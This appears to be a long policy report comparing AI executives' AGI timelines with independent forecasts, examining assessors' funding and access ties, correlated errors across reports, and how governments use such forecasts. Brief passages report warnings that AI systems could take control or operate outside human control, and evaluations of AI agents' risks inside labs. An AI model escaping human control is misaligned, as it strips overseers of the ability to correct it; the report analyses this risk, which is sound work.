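Differences in definition probably make the disagreement look smaller than it is. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system has to rediscover Einstein's work from earlier knowledge alone. The Free Press Journal says the system must derive general relativity from what people knew by 1911, while Exame says it must reach his 1905 discoveries from what they knew by 1901. The LEAP definition doesn't require originality on that scale, and the experts would presumably give a later date if it did. But it sets conditions on price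 and on agreement among the panel that Hassabis's definition lacks. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure the effect by asking its panel to forecast under Hassabis's definition.

The executives also define AGI differently from one another. Kantrowitz told Hassabis at Davos that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called AGI underdefined and wished people would agree that it had "whooshed by". Hassabis disagreed and said AGI should not become a marketing term, according to the transcript Marcus quoted. Both men were running leading laboratories at the time, yet Altman placed AGI in the past and Hassabis placed it at least five years in the future. Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, told *The Guardian* that the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but means less now that systems are already fairly general, Antena 3 reported.

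Allowing for a possible slowdown could change a forecast a great deal. Suppose Hassabis thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2029 if companies continue at full speed, and a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. His overall estimate would then be 40%, making AGI by 2029 unlikely rather than likely. In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, supported him, while Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express. Hassabis hasn't said whether his date allows for a slowdown.

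If Hassabis does mean 50%, generous allowances for age and a slowdown still leave roughly 20 years of real disagreement.

### Automated research and reliability

Much of the disagreement is probably about whether AI will speed up its own development. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

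The cause of an acceleration affects how long it might last. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to models that reason step by step. A new kind of model like this could bring one large gain, followed by smaller ones. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, which could compound as each model helps build a better one. Someone who expects strong compounding will find Hassabis's date reasonable, while someone who expects it to fade will be closer to the LEAP experts. The experts gave their dates six months before METR's report, so it is unknown how many would change their minds after reading it.

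The independent assessments and the executives may also differ on reliability. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can do a task brilliantly when a question is worded one way and fail at something elementary when the wording changes. The LEAP definition covers so many occupations that a few persistent weaknesses could delay AGI for years.

The two issues are connected. If automated research works, it may quickly make AI more reliable. But if AI can become reliable only through years of use in courts, clinics and schools, faster laboratory research would help much less.

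### Whether money or inside knowledge explains the early dates

Sceptics often say that executives give early dates because they have money and status at stake. Anthropic, for example, was preparing in November for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its technology seem to be advancing quickly.

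A company can also have reasons to play down its progress, because fast progress attracts regulators as well as investors and can trigger the company's own safety rules. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to thezvi. Amodei called for a slowdown two months before the planned listing, and Hassabis gave later dates during 2025, when Google had as much to gain from an early one. Incentives are a good reason to ask executives for evidence, but they don't justify adding a fixed number of years to every executive's date.

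The other common explanation is that executives see models the public doesn't, and in 2026 they did have that advantage. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. According to thezvi, the public models alone could still suggest that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models rule that out.

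METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up was much higher than some outsiders had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic came closer with an estimate of 1.5 times or more, which it gave in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report. The three figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

Impressions from people inside a company are much less reliable than the company's data, and an official who interviews an executive gets something closer to impressions than to data. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because helping one person work faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026)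 had already criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's report also gives a rough idea of how far inside knowledge can move a forecast. The report was the largest reason Lifland moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That change is big but far smaller than the gap between Hassabis and the LEAP experts. Inside knowledge could explain most of that gap only if it changed people's minds about whether progress will compound.

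Anthropic may be withholding stronger evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. If a co-founder is that unsure, the cut material might not settle the question for officials either.

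### The executives' record

By 15 August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 12 predictions. Four had missed, three of them by company heads:

- **Amodei:** AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- **Musk:** AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Altman:** AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the fourth prediction in 2016, when he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do.

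The only prediction that came true was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached gold with 35 points out of 42.

Three misses out of three is a poor record but a very small sample. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also uses two AI models to check verdicts, and one, Grok, comes from Musk's own company. A "missed" verdict doesn't show whether a date was wrong by months or decades.

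Executives have also been right. In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that no laboratory would reach AGI that year, and under his definition none did. This was an easy prediction, but Musk got a similar one wrong. In November, after METR had found that progress kept accelerating, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had expected this and had begun the process with METR earlier in the year for that reason. Because he wrote this after the result, it is weaker evidence than a published forecast.

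The LEAP panel's best-known errors were in the other direction, since it underestimated AI's scores on programming and mathematics tests. Amodei's and Altman's errors were mostly about AI doing real work rather than test scores. Both kinds of error would occur if AI improved quickly on tests and more slowly at work. An official might therefore move the panel's forecasts of test results earlier and the executives' forecasts of workplace change later, rather than average the two groups' dates for AGI.

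### Outsiders with dates as early as the executives'

Sources independent of the companies can also expect advanced AI very soon. Lifland and colleagues now give an earlier date for automated AI research than OpenAI does. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the forecast synthesis that RAND Europe used, extrapolated from Anthropic's own automation figures. He found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year, according to thezvi.

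Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the American safety institute, also expects very rapid progress soon. In November he warned that AI systems could take control within six to 12 months and called for a pause, according to TheZvi. His warning is about loss of control, so it isn't directly comparable with a date for AGI. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which is a possibility rather than a median forecast.

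The outsiders with early forecasts have revised them at about the same times as Hassabis. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a date of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. At that time, his group's model put superintelligence in 2034, and Hassabis was saying five to ten years. Both men moved to earlier dates during 2026. They were probably reacting to many of the same new AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

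Several of these dates will soon be testable. Lifland and colleagues give 2027, Amodei's range ends in January 2028, and OpenAI's target is March 2028. An education ministry whose plan runs to 2035 could schedule a review for April 2028 and put off its hardest-to-reverse decisions until then. If the systems have not arrived by then, the ministry will have good reason to give the next early date less weight.

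## How independent the assessments are

Officials consult outside bodies partly because company heads may gain from giving an early date for AGI. But many of those bodies have ties to the companies through money, staff or access to unreleased models. The bodies also share funders, people and data with one another, so several can make the same mistake even when no company has influenced them.

### Who pays

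The best-documented case of a company funding an assessment involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the time of that announcement. It explained that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions only after a contractor complained online that the contributing mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's involvement, as Fortune (2025) reported.

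Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement. But according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

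The worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. In a reply to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to do this. This is a weak safeguard because outsiders can't check it. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without running its own test on held-back problems. Epoch AI was therefore preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This is a much stronger safeguard, though a company with good mathematicians could still work out some answers.

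Epoch AI promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access from the start. It now lists its work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes. The list gives no amounts and may omit engagements under $30,000, so officials can't calculate what share of Epoch AI's income comes from AI companies. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. The hedge makes sense, but it gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the success of the industry whose progress it measures.

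METR accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from such employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept large amounts of free model use, for its own research as well as for evaluations, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. If a company ended this free use, METR's research could become much more expensive.

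Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks developers to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of developers in which they have a financial interest. Financial auditors work on similar terms. Charging developers still makes Apollo dependent on its clients, whereas METR depends on donors.

Funding from donors can be as concentrated as income from clients. Epoch AI's published list of large donations totals about $50 million since 2022, excluding one gift with no stated amount. About $48 million of that, or 96%, came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both Epoch AI and METR. AISI also funds METR, so an official who uses METR's results to confirm AISI's is relying on a body that AISI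 helps fund.

Donors can influence results without asking for particular ones, by funding people who already expect fast progress. METR's stated mission is based on the view that AI will probably at some point be able to do most of what humans can do, and that people could lose control of it. Someone who thought this far-fetched would be unlikely to fund METR. Epoch AI says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and recommends no policies. Its 2023 review included very late dates from quantitative models, which is some evidence that donors didn't dictate early ones.

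### Shared staff and reviewers

The Government Office for Science thanks 16 outside experts for reviewing its 2026 scenarios or advising on them. Two of them, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, work for companies that develop AI. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and co-wrote the paper by Morris and colleagues from which the office took its stricter definition of AGI. An official who checks Hassabis's date against the scenarios is therefore using a document that one of Hassabis's longest-standing colleagues reviewed or advised on.

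The office adds that the scenarios do not necessarily reflect the experts' views. This protects the experts, but the office would have to publish the reviewers' comments for readers to know what Legg asked it to change. Half of the 16 experts work at universities, so two company employees are unlikely to have decided the outcome.

Overlaps between the supposedly independent bodies are more common. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD scenarios, was another of the 16 experts. AISI staff joined the project team for the scenarios and also help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Besiroglu, who apologised over FrontierMath, helped write the interim international report of May 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted a much smaller speed-up in AI progress than METR later found at Anthropic, is now listed as METR technical staff.

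People also move between companies and their assessors. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. People who have worked for developers know how they operate, but may still feel loyal to their former employer or own shares in it. They can also become harsh critics, as Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI, so officials can't infer someone's bias from where they used to work.

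The prospect of working at an AI company may matter more, because evaluators have a reason not to embarrass a company they might want to join. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's hiring, especially because pay at AI companies is rising so fast. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its company assessments.

### What evaluators give up for access

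Most of METR's evaluations require a developer's help. METR lists 15 between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

The terms of a partnership can restrict what METR publishes. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and some internal information. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team also looks after the company's reputation.

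METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four could veto the public report, though each could remove its own confidential information. A company could also leave the project without METR telling the public, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of any of that information. Readers therefore wouldn't know if a fifth company had taken part and left because the findings looked bad.

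METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments. Its openness about these choices is valuable, but officials have to rely on METR to disclose them. METR's confidentiality policy (METR, 2026) has six levels and covers information about company relationships and funding as well as technical secrets.

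AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models, though not for money. The UK government set it up partly to provide publicly accountable evaluations, since developers' own tests follow no common standard. In August 2026 Britain still had not announced compulsory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A developer unhappy with AISI's work could therefore stop cooperating on unreleased models.

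In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, according to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it aims to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second aim makes AISI an adviser to companies whose products it assesses.

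AISI has become more open about its results. In May 2024 it identified five models only by colours such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Its first trends report, in December 2025, also named no models, but in 2026 AISI published results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials still need to know whether a developer could delay, edit or block a result. AISI could state this in one sentence at the top of each report, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

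These restrictions mainly leave officials less certain. They don't consistently make AI look more or less advanced than it is. For example, the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's November study might have pointed to either faster or slower progress.

### The same sources behind many documents

The reference list of the 2026 UK scenarios has 160 entries. The table counts each entry once, under its named author or publisher.

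| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI developers under their own names, plus OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 25 |
| Epoch AI | 13 |
| METR, including Kwa and colleagues | 3 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 editions | 3 |
| AISI | 2 |
| OECD scenarios | 1 |
| All others | 113 |

(The developers are Anthropic, with 11 entries, OpenAI with 5, Google with 3, Amazon with 2, and Meta and Microsoft with 1 each. Altman has 2. The 2025 safety report appears twice.)

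The evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from far fewer places than the variety of the list suggests, because many of the 113 other entries concern jobs, trade or public opinion. Six of the seven citations in the passage on computing power are to Epoch AI, and the figures on how fast task lengths are growing come from METR. Counting by named publisher also understates the companies' share, because many papers by their researchers list only personal names. Hassabis, for example, is the first author of one on neuroscience and AI.

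The developers' 25 entries are less worrying than they look. Several of Anthropic's describe its own products or how customers use them, and the company is the natural source for that information. The office cites Altman for the claim that companies know how to build AGI, but presents it as the companies' assertion, not as a finding.

The official documents also rely on one another. The British scenarios cite the OECD paper and the International AI Safety Report, which reprinted the OECD's scenarios. All three use METR's time horizons, so a mistake like the one METR corrected in March 2026 can bias them all in the same direction.

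### How many opinions six reports are worth

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra reports. If *n* reports are equally reliable, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, together they are worth this many independent reports:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent reports whose average would have the same variance as the average of *n* correlated reports. Variance here measures how far an average tends to be from the truth. If each report's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent reports has variance *v*/*n*. If the errors have correlation *r*, they cancel less, so the variance becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

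| Reports | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, six reports count as 1.5 independent ones. The 0.6 is only illustrative, and the true figure would differ from one pair of reports to another. But the table shows why collecting more reports of the same kind soon stops helping. With a correlation of *r*, no number of reports can count as more than 1/*r* independent ones, which is about 1.7 when *r* is 0.6.

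Suppose each of six forecasts of AGI's arrival is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by about four years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would typically be wrong by about eight years. An education ministry that assumed independence would be far too confident about whether AGI would arrive before its teacher-training plan ends in 2035.

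Adding a different kind of source helps much more than adding another similar report. If the errors in six equally reliable reports have a correlation (*r*) of 0.6, the six together are as informative as 1.5 independent reports. A seventh report like them raises that figure to 1.52, while an equally reliable one with unrelated errors raises it to 2.5, if the official weights the evidence properly.

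### What the ties bring

The correlation in the formula is between the assessments' errors, not their conclusions. Two accurate thermometers in the same room agree because both are right. If METR has the best measurements of how long a task AI can complete, official reports should use them, and leaving them out to look independent would make a report worse. Readers make a mistake when they count each report that repeats the measurements as new confirmation.

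Ties to industry also give assessors data, money and expertise. METR could detect the acceleration at Anthropic partly because it had data on models the public hadn't seen. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise for FrontierMath. Without a company sponsor, officials might have had a smaller test or none.

Distance from industry is no guarantee of accuracy either. JASON took nearly all its briefings from universities and government, and still underestimated deep learning.

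The existing reports would therefore benefit most from evidence with different weaknesses, even if its producers weren't fully independent. AISI's cyber tests partly qualify because AISI uses its own tasks, so a mistake in METR's timings wouldn't affect them. The education ministry could go further by choosing a fixed sample of teachers' work, such as lesson plans and marking, and having teachers judge the leading models' attempts at it each year. The results would show how fast AI was improving at the work the ministry is training people to do, though they wouldn't give a date for AGI.

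## How much weight officials give these assessments

An education ministry could read independent assessments of AI and still write the same teacher-training plan. A citation in the plan would be the weakest sign that the ministry had given an assessment any weight. Use in planning would be a stronger sign, for example if staff checked whether the plan would still work in a future the assessment describes. The strongest sign would be a changed decision, for example if the ministry read a forecast and decided as a result to keep training places it had meant to cut.

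Officials often cite sources, but they can look for one after deciding what to say. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, appears to have taken a claim about AI from a study reporting that scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned the study in May 2025, and a spokesperson did not deny that it was her source, according to Science|Business.

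### British departments and the 2030 scenarios

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030 rather than just citing them. It took high AI capability as given and kept only the three scenarios in which AI advances furthest. The scenarios could therefore influence which problems the department prepared for, but not its view of how capable AI will be. They have no probabilities attached, so the department must have taken that view from another source or assumed it.

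Whether the assumption is prudent depends on the plan. A plan to protect hospitals from automated cyberattacks is more likely to fail if progress is fast, but a plan to train fewer radiologists because software will read the scans is more likely to fail if progress is slow, a case the department left out. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have failed in that case.

Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wants the scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Her office advises departments to test their plans against each scenario and work out what to monitor to tell which one is approaching. It also suggests choosing a desirable future and working backwards from 2030 to find the steps that lead there.

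Departments only partly share a baseline if each picks its own scenarios. If the education department kept only the two slower ones, for example, the Treasury could receive two spending bids that cited the same document but assumed different AI systems in the same year.

The health department's exercise counts as use in planning. It would count as a changed decision only if it had led to a different budget or policy, and the choice of scenarios alone doesn't show that it did.

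Well-documented cases from other departments and governments are hard to find. The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in the same month that he warned a parliamentary committee about AI, but a warning doesn't commit any department to spending money or changing a plan.

### The Commission president's "next year"

The European Commission has used a forecast of AI progress in a budget argument, but the forecast came mostly from company heads. On 20 May 2025 its president said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, Commission text).

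Von der Leyen wanted the next EU budget to be more flexible. The EU committed 90% of its current budget from the start, and she said this left far too little room to respond to floods, war and fast-changing technology. AI was one of several examples, and her argument was just as strong without it. In the next sentence of the speech, she undercut the forecast by saying it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle.

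The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. About three months later, the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio.

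On 10 November 2025 the Irish group published an open letter from 73 scientists asking her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence. Within a week more than 200 people had signed, according to two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

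The letter names the three executives but leaves out Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company, so the Commission's sources look more one-sided than they were. But his inclusion among those sources doesn't show that the Commission relied on an independent assessment. The international reports he chairs describe a range of possible speeds of AI progress, so they provide no basis for "next year".

The list may not show what von der Leyen's staff had read before the speech. The Irish group complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply contained a link associated with ChatGPT, L'Indipendente reported. The link could mean that staff looked for sources to justify the claim only after the request arrived, but they may instead have used ChatGPT to track down documents they already knew.

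A spokesperson told the scientists that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios, which Bengio and the Government Office for Science also advise.

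Nobody can settle whether the original statement came true, because there is no agreed test for "approach human reasoning". The date von der Leyen presented as outdated is also still the conditional median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

The same expectation appears in the Commission's AI Continent plan, where it carries more weight than in a speech. Shrishak and Birhane quote the plan as expecting the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase gives no date, so it would be hard to show that any spending in the plan depends on one. Shrishak and Birhane want policymakers to stop using the terms AGI and superintelligence. That would keep executives' dates out of official plans, but also make it harder for officials to use the independent forecasts that contradict those dates.

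EU diplomats have since made some of the critics' arguments. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an EEAS statement to a UN meeting, they said governments were making major decisions "based on projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure". They called for independent evidence and praised the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### When company heads asked for a slower pace

White House officials do not always do what company heads tell them. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Washington gave almost no substantive response, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

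Two days before the essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI", and said it was leading China. He did not back Amodei's call when it came.

This reasoning doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. A president who wants to stay ahead of China has the same reason to hurry whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and an early date may make him hurry more. So a better forecast, whoever produced it, probably wouldn't have changed his answer.

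Executives seem to have more influence when they want the government to do less. Michael Garcia, who left the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had called the president to object to possible new policies, and that officials had then changed or dropped them. Garcia is one former official and the article names no specific policy, but his account would explain why the White House could disregard company heads in September and still be open to them at other times.

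Sanger and Volz compare the White House's response with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney held that the government had to act on even a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, recently put the risk of mass extinction from AI over the next decade above 10%. His figure is one insider's judgment, so officials have reason to doubt it. But the comparison shows that a risk's probability doesn't determine how governments respond to it.

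On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. It does not limit the pace of development. The news agency IANS, summarising an article by India Narrative, reported that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. Two American reports due around the end of January 2027 may show whether officials have looked at any independent forecast.

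### What national security officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare view of what officials believe. It reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include retired generals and former senior officials at the State and Defense Departments. The rest are mostly academics and technical specialists.

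The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Best guess for AGI-like systems | Median 2032 |
| Share whose best guess is 2032 or earlier | 63% |
| Share whose best guess is 2035 or earlier | 80% |
| Best guess for the move to superintelligence | Median 2038, though 20 people said never |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
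| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39% confident, 5% very confident, 39% sceptical |

The 80% figure is the share of people whose own median date for AGI was 2035 or earlier, not the chance of AGI by 2035.

The median of 2032 is 18 years earlier than the conditional median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The definitions differ, but the choice of respondents probably contributes to the gap too. The think tank recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a group may overrepresent people who think AI is important.

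The result might also have been different if everyone had finished the survey. If only half of the 239 people who didn't finish had answered 2035 or earlier, the share among all 350 would have been about 60%, compared with 80% of those who finished. Even then, the think tank's contacts would not be typical of American officials.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and partnered on the project. In October 2025 it organised a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. Early dates and high estimates of risk help that campaign. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose own panel gives much later dates.

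The write-up is less balanced on this point than readers might expect given who wrote it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates "sit close to" those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI. They don't cite the Forecasting Research Institute's panel there, though its results had come out in June.

The survey shows what these people expect, but not whether those expectations came from an independent assessment, an executive or their own use of AI. It suggests that believing advanced AI will arrive soon isn't enough to make a government act. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. Yet respondents described their institutions as slow to react, and one wrote, "We are fighting the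 war of 2023 still."

Many respondents also thought the government relied too much on what companies tell it. One complained that it had "no independent capacity for evaluation". That is an overstatement, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own test of a leading Chinese model shortly before. Respondents may have meant military uses in particular, or may not have seen the centre's results.

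A minority of respondents rejected the question of when AGI would arrive. One argued that the government could improve its use of AI in national security without judging how likely AGI was. This is sensible for buying software, but it doesn't help an official whose decision depends on what AI will be able to do in ten years.

### Why influence is hard to trace

A decision made soon after an assessment may not have been influenced by it. When companies release a much stronger model, forecasters move their dates earlier and ministers become more worried, often within the same few weeks. A minister may then cite the latest forecast when announcing a new policy that the model's release alone would have prompted.

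In other cases, secrecy hides how much weight officials gave an assessment. A government could base a decision on a classified estimate but cite a public report instead, which would lead outsiders to overestimate the report's influence. It could also receive a secret warning and decide not to act on it, and outsiders would never learn of the warning.

An assessment can influence officials without visibly changing policy. If an education ministry reads a forecast that advanced AI will arrive late and keeps its existing plan, it looks the same to outsiders as a ministry that never read the forecast. Garcia's account has the same difficulty, since a policy that officials drop before announcing it rarely leaves a public record.

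No published study has measured how often an independent assessment of AI timelines changes a government decision, or whether officials trust it more than an executive's statement. Researchers could test part of this by giving 100 officials a briefing with Demis Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 and another 100 the same briefing with the expert panel's 2050, naming the source in only some copies. If everyone then divided the same imaginary training budget, the differences would show how much the date and its source each mattered. The results would be only a rough guide to real decisions, because officials may spend imaginary money more freely than their own department's.

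The education ministry could collect better evidence of how much weight its staff give forecasts, at almost no cost. Before reading the next forecast, staff could write down how many training places they intend to fund and what chance of AGI by 2035 they are assuming. They could record both figures again after reading it and keep the two versions on file.
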